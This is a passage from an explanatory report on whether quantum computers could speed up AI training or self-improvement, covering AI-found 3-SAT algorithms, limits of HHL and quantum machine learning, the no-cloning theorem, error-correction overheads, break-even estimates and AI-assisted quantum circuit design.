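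Linear algebra looks like the closest match, but the large savings depend on how many steps it takes to load the data and read out the answer. If a quantum algorithm solves a system of equations in a thousand steps, but loading the numbers takes a billion, the whole job takes about a billion. Kammerlander and colleagues note that reading out the answer causes the same problem if the user needs the full solution rather than a summary of it. The savings remain when a short formula can generate the data, but this is rarely possible for the text, images and code that AI models learn from.

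The evidence for linear algebra is also at an earlier stage than the evidence for factoring. Researchers can produce specific factoring problems that they expect a quantum computer to solve faster than any known classical method. For linear algebra, they have evidence about how the number of steps grows in the hardest cases, but they have yet to find many specific cases where a quantum computer would be faster. The same is true of most of the simulation problems.

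Kammerlander and colleagues recommend starting with a known quantum advantage and looking for a use for it. Starting with an important problem and trying to invent a quantum algorithm for it seldom works, because most practical problems lack the necessary mathematical structure. This judgement is notable because many of the compendium's contributors work at Google and Microsoft, which are trying to build quantum computers. The list of known advantages may grow, since researchers find new quantum algorithms every year. Simulation already offers a plausible indirect benefit to AI through better materials, but a new material still has to be tested and manufactured before it speeds up anything.

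### How a classical algorithm overtook Grover's search

All these comparisons use the best classical algorithms known today, which can be improved. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic improved the classical algorithm in one of the most famous comparisons.

The 3-SAT problem has *n* variables that can each be on or off, and a list of rules that each involve at most three variables, such as "*a* is on, or *b* is off, or *c* is on". The task is to find out whether some setting of the variables obeys every rule. Many problems in planning and checking chip designs can be written in this form. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, and Grover's search takes about 2^(*n*/2).

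In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero, though *c* may be small. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems depend on this assumption.

OpenAI's model found a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, and Anthropic's paper, which has a different algorithm, is dated the same day. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Paturi was surprised and that the computer scientist Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated.

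Both algorithms count the settings that obey all the rules. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with a small example that has three variables, *a*, *b* and *c*, and two rules, "*a* or *b* is on" and "*b* or *c* is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share *b*, a computer can't simply count the solutions for each rule separately and multiply the results, which would be much quicker than trying every combination when there are many variables.

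The algorithm gradually removes the link. With 1 for on and 0 for off, it replaces *b* in the second rule with the mixture (1 − *T*)*b* + *Tc*. When *T* is 0, the puzzle is unchanged. When *T* is 1, the second rule contains only *c*, so the puzzle splits into two parts with 3 and 1 solutions, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. In between, the total follows the straight line 5 − 2*T*. The algorithm can calculate the line's height and slope at *T* = 1, where the puzzle is easy, and follow the line back to *T* = 0 to get 5. Real puzzles produce more complicated curves, and most of the difficulty is in calculating their slopes and higher rates of change with little computation.

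Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as 2 to the power of a constant times

*n log log n / √(log n)*.

As *n* grows, this exponent shrinks as a fraction of *n*, so it eventually falls below *n*/2, the exponent for Grover's search. For large enough *n*, the new algorithm therefore needs fewer steps on an ordinary computer than Grover's search needs on a quantum computer, where people had expected a saving.

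But the fraction falls extremely slowly. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a hypothesis from 1990, which implies that no algorithm for 3-SAT can reduce the exponent to a fixed lower power of *n*, such as *n*^0.9. Neither new algorithm does that, so 3-SAT may still be almost as hard as people believed.

The new algorithms are also useless for real puzzles. Dias and Lima calculate that if the unstated constant in OpenAI's general result were 3, the algorithm would be faster than trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ variables, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. They also found that OpenAI's proof for puzzles with a limited number of rules per variable guarantees no gain for any puzzle that anybody could write down.

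Anthropic's algorithm has a similar problem. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares it with the best earlier methods for counting solutions to puzzles with as many rules as variables, and estimates that the original version beats them only above about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules. Majdoddin, working with Claude models, reduced this to about 2⁴²⁰ within days of the announcement, which still leaves the algorithm far from any use. According to Majdoddin, both companies' papers state that nobody is meant to run their algorithms.

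Older classical algorithms had already beaten a plain Grover search on puzzles of a realistic size. *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (Kovacs-Deak, 2021) lists a randomised method by Timon Hertli that takes about 1.308ⁿ steps, compared with about 1.414ⁿ for Grover's. Hertli's method repeats a short random trial until one succeeds, so a quantum computer could use Grover's search on the trials. The following figures for 100 variables are rough and ignore how long each step takes.

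| Method | Computer | Steps for 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Try every setting | Classical | 10³⁰ |
| Grover's search over the settings | Quantum | 900 trillion |
| Hertli's random trials | Classical | 500 billion |
| Grover's search over Hertli's trials | Quantum | 700,000 |

The better algorithm alone saves more steps than the quantum computer alone, and the two savings can be combined here, though this is not always possible. The October algorithms, for example, calculate an exact total instead of repeating random trials, so Grover's search has no obvious place in them.

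## Would a quantum computer help an AI learn or rewrite itself?

Nobody has shown that a quantum computer would train or run today's large AI models faster than classical chips do. The strongest recent result in favour of quantum machine learning, from April 2026, proves that a quantum computer can need far less memory, but a classical computer with enough memory can do the same work in a similar time. An AI that kept part of its state in qubits would also lose some of the easy copying and inspection that help digital AI improve.

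### The work in a training run

A large neural network consists mainly of matrices of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. To run the network, a computer turns the input into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by the first matrix, applies a simple non-linear rule (such as replacing negative numbers with zero) and passes the result to the next matrix. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A language model with 65 billion weights therefore needs about 130 billion operations for each word or part of a word it processes.

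In training, the computer also works backwards through the matrices to find out how the error would change if each weight changed. It then adjusts every weight by the rule

*new weight = old weight − η × slope*,

where the slope is the rate at which the error rises with that weight, and *η* (eta) sets the size of the step. If a weight is 2, its slope is 0.5 and *η* is 0.1, the new weight is 1.95. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, put the cost of the backward pass at about twice that of the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much work as running the model on it. One of their examples is the 65-billion-weight version of the language model LLaMA, which took 21 days to train on 2,048 graphics chips.

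A quantum computer would have to take in a huge amount of ordinary data during such a run and output billions of ordinary numbers at the end.

### Solving linear equations with a quantum computer

Many proposals for quantum machine learning build on HHL, an algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd described in *Quantum algorithm for solving linear systems of equations* (posted in 2008, published in 2009). HHL deals with equations of the form *Ax = b*, where *A* is a matrix, *b* is a known list of *N* numbers and *x* is the unknown list.

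Every matrix of the kind HHL handles has certain directions that it only stretches or shrinks. Suppose *A* stretches the first direction by 2 and the second by 4, and *b* is 6 in the first direction and 4 in the second. To find *x*, one divides each part of *b* by its stretch factor, which gives 3 and 1. HHL does this in superposition. It loads *b* as amplitudes, writes each direction's stretch factor into spare qubits, and uses those qubits to scale each amplitude by the right amount. The number of steps grows as

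*log(N) s²κ²/ε*,

where *s* is the number of non-zero entries in each row of *A*, *ε* is the permitted error and *κ* (kappa) is the condition number, the ratio of the largest stretch factor to the smallest. For a trillion equations, the logarithm is only about 40.

To get this saving on a practical problem, a user has to meet three conditions.

The first is a quick way to load the data, since slow loading would cancel the saving. Many proposals assume a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which could look up many stored numbers in superposition, but a large one would be very hard to build. Keeping it working would also take so many classical processors that they could often solve the original problem themselves, according to *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026).

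A high condition number makes the solution very sensitive to small errors. The equations *x + y = 2* and *x + 1.001y = 2.001* have the solution *x* = 1, *y* = 1. Changing 2.001 to 2.002 changes the solution to *x* = 0, *y* = 2. This system's condition number is about 4,000, and HHL's running time grows with the square of the condition number. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes that if the condition number grows in proportion to *N*, HHL offers no speedup.

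Reading out the answer is the third difficulty. In the example with the answers 3 and 1, measuring the final state gives "first" 90% of the time and "second" 10% of the time, because the probabilities are proportional to the squares of 3 and 1. A single reading reveals neither number. Recovering a full list of *N* numbers takes at least about *N* runs of the algorithm, so HHL saves time only if a summary, such as a weighted average of the entries, is enough.

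### The cost of training a network this way

Liu and colleagues proposed training a neural network with an algorithm of this kind. A network's error is not a linear function of its weights, so they treat products of weights as extra unknowns, which lets them write a series of training steps as one set of linear equations. With 1,000 weights and products of up to three of them, each step has about a billion unknowns, but the base-2 logarithm of a billion is only about 30.

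Wolf and colleagues estimated how long this would take for 100 training steps, generously assuming that only 100 numbers in the answer are nonzero.

| What the comparison includes | Weights needed before the quantum method is faster | Time taken at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations, compared with a classical solver | about 1,000 | 10⁹ seconds (30 years) |
| Loading and readout as well | about 1 million | 10¹⁹ seconds (300 billion years) |
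| The whole job, compared with ordinary training | about 10²¹ | over 10²⁰ seconds (3 trillion years) |

Readout causes most of the jump between the first two rows, because recovering 100 numbers with an error of 1% takes about 10 billion runs.

The method in the last row also needs a classical computer to calculate the slope for every weight once before the quantum computer can start. Ordinary training does this at each of the 100 steps, so even for an infinitely large network the quantum method could be at most about 100 times as fast. A self-improvement loop would get this speedup only once.

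Some of the assumptions favour the quantum computer. The classical machine in the comparison performs a billion operations a second, hundreds of thousands of times fewer than a single modern AI chip. Other assumptions make the quantum computer look slower. Wolf and colleagues base their estimates on an older quantum solver and assume that all the runs happen one after another. Better solvers and many quantum computers working in parallel could greatly reduce the times. But the answer would still have to contain very few non-zero weights. If a tenth of the weights are non-zero, the quantum method never overtakes ordinary training.

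### How a classical algorithm caught up in recommendation

One way around the readout problem is to choose a task with a very short answer, such as recommending a film. A streaming service has a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, and most of the entries are missing. People's tastes follow a limited number of patterns, so a computer can estimate the missing entries from the others. In 2017 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm that prepares a state in which the films a user would probably like have large amplitudes, so a single reading gives one good recommendation. The number of steps depended only on the logarithm of the table's size, and researchers regarded this as an exponential speedup on a practical task.

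The advantage lasted about a year. In *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018), Ewin Tang compared the quantum algorithm with a classical one that had equally convenient access to the data. Suppose a user's row contains the numbers 3 and 4. The quantum computer loads them as amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, so a reading gives the first film 36% of the time and the second 64% of the time. If the service also stores the squares and their sum (9, 16 and 25), a classical computer can pick films with the same probabilities. Tang showed that such samples are enough to produce good recommendations, and that the time needed does not depend directly on the size of the table either.

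Other researchers then used the same approach to remove the exponential advantage from several more quantum algorithms, including versions of HHL for matrices with only a few important patterns. Much of the apparent quantum speedup had come from assuming that the data was already arranged in a convenient form.

Quantum algorithms still have a smaller advantage. Let *ρ* (rho) be a number whose square roughly counts the important directions in a matrix. For well-conditioned equations, quantum algorithms need about *ρ* queries to the data and the best classical ones need about *ρ*⁴. In October, Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* that no classical algorithm with Tang's kind of access can do much better than *ρ*⁴ in the worst case. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the main proof. For a matrix with 10,000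 important directions, *ρ* is about 100, so a quantum algorithm needs roughly 100 queries and a classical one roughly 100 million.

A saving this large is much more likely than a quadratic one to make up for the slowness of quantum hardware. But Chakrabarti and colleagues proved it for matrices they constructed to be hard, and they did not count the resources needed to store the data in the required form. The task they studied is also to draw one sample from the answer, while a training run has to produce every weight.

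### Streaming data through a small quantum computer

Zhao and colleagues developed quantum oracle sketching, a way to load data without a QRAM. The quantum computer receives one random piece of data at a time, uses it to make a small change to its qubits, and then discards it.

An amplitude has a direction, called its phase, like the hand of a clock. Turning it by half a circle reverses the amplitude's sign. Suppose the data are a list of 1,000 entries, each marked yes or no, and the computer receives a million entries drawn from it at random. For each yes it receives, it turns that entry's phase by a thousandth of half a circle. Each entry turns up about 1,000 times, so the phases for the yes entries end up close to half a circle, while the others don't change. This reverses the signs of all the yes entries, as the checking routine does in Grover's search, without storing the list.

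The entries do not all turn up equally often, so the phases are slightly wrong. To keep the total error below *ε* in an algorithm that makes *Q* queries, the computer needs a number of samples that grows as

*NQ²/ε*.

Each query uses up fresh data, which accounts for one factor of *Q*, and an algorithm with more queries needs each one to be more accurate, which accounts for the other. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this scaling. Grover's search makes about √*N* queries, so it would need about *N*² samples, far more than a classical computer needs to collect the whole list. The streaming method is therefore worthwhile only for algorithms with a more than quadratic advantage.

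Zhao and colleagues applied it to two standard tasks in machine learning. One is classification, in which a computer learns to sort items into two groups, such as positive and negative film reviews. The other is dimension reduction, in which it summarises many measurements of each item in a single number that captures the largest differences between items. In both cases they proved that:

- a quantum computer needs a number of qubits that grows only polynomially with the logarithm of the number of features (for reviews, the number of different words);
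- a classical computer that sees the same number of samples needs memory that grows almost in proportion to the number of features.

If the data keep changing while the underlying rule stays nearly the same, a classical machine with less memory than this needs many more samples, and the number grows faster than any polynomial. Unlike the case for Shor's algorithm, the proof does not depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. It uses examples in which each useful fact is spread over samples that arrive far apart, so a classical machine has to store a lot of information before it can combine those samples. The quantum algorithm also works on easier data, provided that each item has few non-zero features and the equations are well conditioned.

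Specially constructed examples say little about ordinary data, so Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on film reviews, gene activity in blood cells, newsgroup posts and chemical compounds. They did not run the quantum circuits, which would have been too large to simulate. Because the quantum algorithm provably converges to the exact answer, they calculated that answer classically and counted the qubits the algorithm would need. For classification, their formula is

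*2 log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 3*,

with each logarithm rounded up, where *N* is the number of items, *D* the number of features and *s* the largest number of non-zero entries in any row or column. With 50,000 reviews, 100,000 different words and no word in more than 30,000 reviews, this comes to 54. If all three numbers double, it rises to 57.

These are logical qubits, reliable qubits that engineers build from many error-prone physical ones. On data sets of film reviews and blood cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits matched classical methods that needed about 10,000 times as much memory if they also streamed the data, and about a million times as much if they stored it. The comparison counts one qubit as one stored number and leaves out classical methods designed for a particular data set, which might do better.

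### Does the memory saving also save time?

A million times the memory of 60 qubits is 60 million numbers, which would fit on a phone. The saving would matter more for data too large to store. Zhao's example in Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* is the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, which produces petabytes of data an hour and keeps the data from perhaps one collision in 100,000.

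Zhao and colleagues explain that the method spends most of its running time loading the data, and that this time grows roughly in proportion to the number of items. The quantum computer is much faster than a classical one that is short of memory. But if the classical computer has enough memory to hold the data, its running time grows at a similar rate, and it may be faster in practice because its operations are quicker. Zhao and colleagues hope to shorten the loading time by carrying out many of the small phase changes in parallel, but they have not yet worked out how much time this would save.

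AI companies already store their training data and read it many times, so they are like the classical computer with enough memory. The two tasks are also much simpler than training a language model. The classifier adds up weighted features and checks whether the total is above or below zero, whereas a language model passes its input through many layers with a non-linear rule between them. Zhao writes that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models, though he hopes quantum AI will eventually overtake classical AI.

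An outside assessment suggests that even the simpler tasks are some way off. Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, points out that the qubits have to keep their state while the data arrive, and that the controller has to accept new data during a calculation. Current quantum computers mostly run jobs that users have fixed in advance, so Markidis tried a version in which a classical computer first collects the samples and turns them into a circuit.

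In a classical simulation, this version matched DNA sequences to the right family 99% of the time, using about half as many samples as there were short stretches of DNA in the data. But a smaller example with nine qubits and 1,024 samples needed about a million two-qubit operations, roughly 1,000 per sample. Combining repeated samples reduced the total to about 400,000 at best, still far too many for current machines. Collecting the samples first also removes the guarantee of a memory saving.

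Other researchers insert small quantum circuits into an otherwise classical network. *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports on such models, which have about 890 million weights and process both images and text. Training them took 3.2 to 7.8 hours, compared with 6.6 hours for the classical version. The runs used different stopping rules, so these times are not evidence of a speedup.

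### An AI that could not copy itself

If better algorithms and hardware made it worthwhile to keep part of an AI in qubits, that part would be harder to improve in some ways than a digital AI. Developers can copy a digital model, change the copy, run both versions on the same tests and keep the better one. If a change causes damage, they can go back to a saved version.

None of this works for an unknown quantum state, because no machine can perfectly copy every possible state. This result is called the no-cloning theorem. Suppose a machine correctly copies a qubit that is certain to read 0 and a qubit that is certain to read 1. Quantum operations act on each part of a superposition separately, so if the machine receives a qubit with equal amplitudes for 0 and 1, it produces a superposition of "two 0s" and "two 1s". These two qubits always agree when read, whereas two real copies would be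 independent and would disagree half the time.

*Quantum AGI* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) works out what this would mean for an AI whose hardware and software are both quantum. Such an AI could not back up an unknown part of its state. It also could not read out its own program, edit it and write it back, because it could not reconstruct the original state after reading it. Learning an unknown 50-qubit state in full would take at least about a million billion identical copies, even with the best possible method. People checking what the AI had learned would face the same limits.

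*Hamiltonian Formalism for Comparing Quantum and Classical Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) looks at how the parts of such an AI would affect each other. A digital AI can read a sensor without disturbing what it has learned, but in a quantum AI the result can depend on whether sensing or learning comes first, so an observation may disturb the learning. Perrier also describes a calculation whose steps are all in superposition. If the AI checked which step it had reached, it would keep only that step and lose the rest of the history, though Perrier suggests that spare qubits might help.

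These papers contain mathematical models and no experiments, and Perrier and Bennett say that the practical consequences depend heavily on how engineers build the system. The rule against copying quantum states also applies only to unknown states. An AI with an ordinary written record of the operations that prepared a state can copy the record, edit it and prepare the state again as often as needed. Quantum machine learning commonly works this way already, storing a circuit's adjustable settings as classical numbers.

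The restriction is serious when no such record exists, as in quantum oracle sketching. This method saves memory by discarding each piece of data after use, so rebuilding the state requires another stream of data. Markidis's version keeps a record but loses the guaranteed memory saving. Zhao and colleagues' method can partly avoid the restriction by using repeated runs to produce a compact classical model, which can make any number of predictions and be copied freely, although the quantum state behind it still can't be copied.

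The simplest design would avoid the problem by keeping the AI in ordinary memory and sending only certain calculations to a quantum computer, which would return ordinary numbers. Such an AI could copy, inspect and edit itself as easily as today's models can. The quantum computer would speed up the AI's self-improvement only if one of those calculations was a bottleneck in AI research and ran faster on quantum hardware.

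## How fast are real quantum computers, and can AI speed their development?

An error-corrected quantum computer would perform each basic operation at least a hundred thousand times more slowly than a classical chip, and a quadratic speedup is usually too small to make up for this. AI is already improving quantum computing, mainly by finding more efficient circuits. But new machines still take years to build, and quantum computers have so far done little to speed up AI research.

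### Checking qubits without reading them

A physical qubit makes an error about once in 1,000 operations. Live Science's *Why are quantum computers so error prone?* gives an error rate of about one in a trillion for classical bits. Some useful quantum calculations need around a billion operations, so without error correction they would almost certainly fail early.

A classical computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. A quantum computer can't do this, because it can't copy an unknown state and reading a qubit destroys its superposition. Quantum error correction instead spreads the state of one qubit over several. In the simplest example, a qubit with amplitude *a* for 0 and *b* for 1 becomes three qubits with amplitude *a* for 000 and *b* for 111. The machine then measures only whether the first two qubits agree and whether the last two agree.

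Suppose the first qubit flips, so that the two possibilities become 100 and 011. In both, the first two qubits differ and the last two match. The checks therefore identify the faulty qubit without revealing whether the group represents 0 or 1, and the machine can flip that qubit back. An error can also reverse the sign of an amplitude, so practical codes need a second kind of check.

The whole group acts as one logical qubit. A larger group can survive more errors, but it also has more parts that can fail. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the usual rule for the logical error rate, which is proportional to

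*(p/p\*)^((d+1)/2)*.

Here *p* is the error rate of the physical parts, *p\** is a threshold that depends on the code, and *d* is the code's distance, which rises with the number of errors the code can correct. If *p* is a tenth of *p\**, each step from distance 3 to 5 to 7 cuts the logical error rate tenfold. If *p* is above *p\**, adding qubits makes logical errors more frequent.

### Why a logical operation takes so long

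The checks can also go wrong, so the machine must repeat them many times during a calculation. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) calculated how this affects the machine's speed. The paper comes from Google's quantum laboratory, and its authors include Neven, who proposed the growth law for quantum chips.

They considered the Toffoli gate, which flips one bit if two others are both 1. Programmers can build any ordinary calculation out of such gates. On a machine with superconducting circuits, one round of checks takes about a microsecond. In the surface code, the most widely studied error-correcting code, a Toffoli gate takes about 5.5 rounds for each unit of distance, so with a distance of 30 it takes

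*30 × 5.5 × 1 microsecond ≈ 170 microseconds.*

A classical circuit performs an operation comparable to a quantum computer's Toffoli gate in well under a nanosecond, more than 170,000 times as fast. The classical circuit needs only a few transistors, whereas the quantum computer needs a large block of qubits to prepare a special state that each Toffoli gate uses up. Preparing many of these states at once could make the gates 10 to 100 times faster, but would take many more qubits.

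Machines that use trapped ions (electrically charged atoms) are even slower. Babbush and colleagues estimated that they would take about 17 milliseconds per Toffoli gate. However, ions can exchange information more freely, so these machines may be able to use more efficient codes.

### Where a quadratic speedup breaks even

Suppose a search has *N* candidates. A classical processor takes *c* seconds to check one, and *P* processors share the work, so the search takes *Nc/P* seconds. A quantum computer takes *q* seconds per query and needs about √*N* queries, so its search takes *q*√*N* seconds. Ignoring constants, the two times are equal when

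*√N = P × q/c.*

Both machines then take *Pq²/c* seconds. For a smaller search, the classical processors finish first.

The following figures are illustrative. They assume that a query takes 1 millisecond on the quantum computer and 1 nanosecond on a classical processor.

| Classical processors | Candidates at break-even | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 12 days |
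| 1 million | 10²⁴ | 32 years |

The 17 minutes in the first row is less encouraging than it looks, because it comes from a comparison with one processor, and an AI company would compare a quantum computer with a data centre.

The break-even time depends on the square of *q*, so making queries ten times as fast would cut it from 32 years to about four months. To break even within a month against a million processors, the quantum computer would need to complete a query in about 50 microseconds. That is less than a third of the 170 microseconds that a single Toffoli gate takes, and a query that tested a proposed AI design would need an enormous number of gates.

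Using more quantum computers would also help. If a million of them shared the search, they would break even with a million classical processors after 17 minutes, so the comparison depends on how much searching each type of machine can do per dollar.

### Published estimates

Babbush and colleagues used assumptions that favor the quantum computer more than most real problems would justify. Their query uses only 100 Toffoli gates and takes 17 milliseconds, compared with 33 nanoseconds on one classical processor core. The quantum computer breaks even after 2.4 hours against one core and after about a year against 3,000 cores. They point out that an error-corrected quantum computer would probably need thousands of classical processors anyway to interpret its error checks.

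The ion-trap speed is 100 times slower, so the same formula gives a break-even time 10,000 times longer, or more than 8,000 years against 3,000 cores. But a quartic speedup, which reduces *N* steps to the fourth root of *N*, would break even in about 20 seconds on the superconducting machine. The fourth-power gap that Chakrabarti and colleagues proved in linear algebra is a speedup of this size.

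A newer estimate puts the gap wider because it takes cost into account. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, multiply three factors for superconducting machines:

- operations on physical qubits are about 1,000 times slower than arithmetic on a classical chip;
- error correction makes them about 100 times slower again;
- a dollar buys about 100 million times as much parallel computation on graphics chips.

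The total is 10¹³, so a quadratic speedup helps only when a search has more than 10²⁶ candidates. Gundlach and colleagues also forecast how hardware will improve and apply the results to particular AI tasks, including the search for good training settings, such as the size of each step. Grover's method would need about 10²⁴ candidate settings to be worthwhile, but the largest such search they know of involved several hundred experiments.

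They reach a similar conclusion about matrix multiplication. If a large QRAM existed, a quantum computer could approximately multiply two matrices with *N* rows and columns in about *N*² steps, instead of the *N*³ of the standard method. With an overhead of 10¹³, the quantum method would be faster only for matrices with more than about 10¹³ rows. The main matrices in the large language model Llama 3 are fewer than 20,000 columns wide.

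But better algorithms can greatly lower the break-even point. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) studies quantum versions of random walks, a method for drawing samples from a complicated distribution. Under optimistic hardware assumptions, the best earlier quantum method would overtake the classical one only on a job that took about 1,000 years. The new method would do so on a job that took less than a day on the same hypothetical machine. The result applies to one kind of sampling, but it suggests that other break-even figures may not be permanent either.

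Factoring depends much less on these overheads. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) explains that a quantum computer could factor numbers that no classical computer can as soon as it had enough good qubits, even if each operation were slow. Search requires fast hardware as well as enough qubits. So even if quantum computers soon break encryption, they may not soon speed up AI research.

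### The best machines of late 2026

In October 2026 the company Quantinuum reported the lowest error rate so far for a stored logical qubit. Its Helios machine has 98 qubits, each a barium ion. Lavasani and colleagues prepared a logical qubit, ran 20 rounds of checks, read the result and counted how often it was wrong.

| Code distance | Qubits that hold the state | Qubits used in all | Runs that failed | Errors per million rounds |
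|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 178 of 15,840 | 550 |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 17 of 21,600 | 38 |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 3 of 29,000 | 5 |

Each step in distance cut the errors by a factor of about 12. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* describes the last figure as five uncorrectable errors per million rounds, compared with 772 for Google's Willow chip. "Uncorrectable" is fair if it means that this code and its software failed to correct the errors, since a larger code would probably catch most of them. The figure of five comes from only three failures, and the stated uncertainty range is about 3 to 9 per million.

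The record is also for storing quantum information, which is only part of what a computer must do. When the team ran random sequences of simple two-qubit operations at distance 5, about 7 in 100,000 failed, compared with 95 in 100,000 without error correction. The team couldn't test these operations at distance 7 because one logical qubit takes up most of the machine. The experiment also left out the special states that gates such as the Toffoli consume. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech told New Scientist it remains to be seen whether the error rate stays low in more complex operations.

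The Vanguard USA also reports Quantinuum's projection that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion. The arithmetic is plausible if errors keep falling twelvefold with each step up in code distance. Six more steps would reach distance 19 and cut the error rate from 5 in a million to about 2 in a trillion. At that distance, the code needs 271 physical qubits for each logical qubit, plus extra qubits to check for errors. Nobody has yet tested whether the factor of 12 holds in machines that large.

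Helios is accurate but slow. Lavasani and colleagues found that software could interpret a round of error checks in 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds, about ten times faster than Helios could run one, so a round must take several milliseconds. That is thousands of times longer than the microsecond Babbush and colleagues assumed for superconducting circuits. Helios makes up some of the difference because its ions can interact in any combination, and it needed only one round of checks for every seven simple logical operations.

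IBM uses superconducting circuits and has focused on larger calculations. The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026) reports IBM experiments with up to 70 logical qubits and 438 "hard operations". The US Department of Energy wants 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations by late 2028, which is about 230 times as many operations as in IBM's experiments. OKDiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits* notes that neither IBM nor its partner laboratory precisely defines a hard operation, so the figure is difficult to compare with Quantinuum's.

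IBM plans to build larger quantum computers by connecting many chips. In October it linked two 120-qubit processors and moved quantum states between them with 99% accuracy on average, according to CNews' *Впервые достигнута 99% точность передачи между двумя квантовыми процессорами* (2026). Operations between qubits on different chips were about 95% accurate.

Quantinuum (with Apollo) and IBM (with Starling) both promise a full error-corrected machine by 2029. Starling would have 200 logical qubits and run 100 million operations, according to Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra, el procesador cuántico*. In the generous example from Babbush and colleagues, a quantum search needs about 52 million Toffoli gates to break even with one processor core and about 150 billion to break even with 3,000 cores. If Starling works as planned, it might just match a single core at unstructured search, though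 it could be valuable for simulation.

### What AI has done for quantum computing

After each round of checks, a classical program called a decoder works out which errors probably occurred. It must be accurate, because a wrong guess becomes a logical error, and fast, because some operations cannot continue until it finishes.

Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit, a neural network, was more accurate than earlier decoders on data from Google's Sycamore chip, but it was slow, as *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) explains. AlphaQubit 2, presented in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025), solved much of that problem. It handles a round in less than a microsecond for surface codes up to distance 11. *Modular Neural Decoder for Surface Code Memory and Logic on Superconducting Processors* (October 2026) introduced a decoder that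 works on different machines without a redesign. It also decoded an operation that joins two logical qubits, whereas most earlier work dealt only with memory.

AI decoders do not yet beat conventional ones in every case. Quantinuum (2026) mentions "tailored AI decoders" in its announcement of the Helios record, but the headline result used a conventional search program. At distance 5, that program failed in 17 runs, while the two neural networks failed in 29 and 37. The networks did have the advantage of being fast enough to use during a calculation. The team had trained them only on simulated data, so training on real data may improve them.

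AI is also well suited to calibration, the constant adjustment of a machine's controls. During the Helios experiment, unusual patterns in the checks showed that the machine was tracking its qubits inaccurately, and the team fixed the fault in software. An AI monitoring the same data might find and fix such faults sooner.

The largest recent gains have come from circuit design, where AI looks for ways to do the same calculation with fewer gates and qubits. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest to improve a circuit for breaking a common form of encryption. More than 100 people took part, most of them without a background in quantum computing. They used AI coding agents to cut the number of Toffoli gates roughly in half.

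The contest was possible because a program could check every entry in seconds. Checking an arbitrary quantum circuit on a classical computer becomes infeasible above about 40 qubits. But the most resource-intensive parts of many quantum algorithms do ordinary arithmetic, so a classical computer can simulate them one input at a time. A circuit that failed on more than 1% of inputs would have less than a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing 10,240 random tests. Khattar and colleagues show that a low failure rate on ordinary inputs guarantees a small error on superpositions of them, if the tests sample the inputs in the right proportions.

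AI has since redesigned a complete algorithm. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to rework all four stages of a method for factoring the 2,048-bit numbers that protect much internet traffic. The largest saving came from doing one table lookup for each batch of up to 24 calculations instead of one for every calculation. The redesign cut the number of Toffoli gates by up to 78.6%, from about 4.5 billion to 0.96 billion. If the gates ran one after another at 170 microseconds each, the factoring would take about two days instead of nine.

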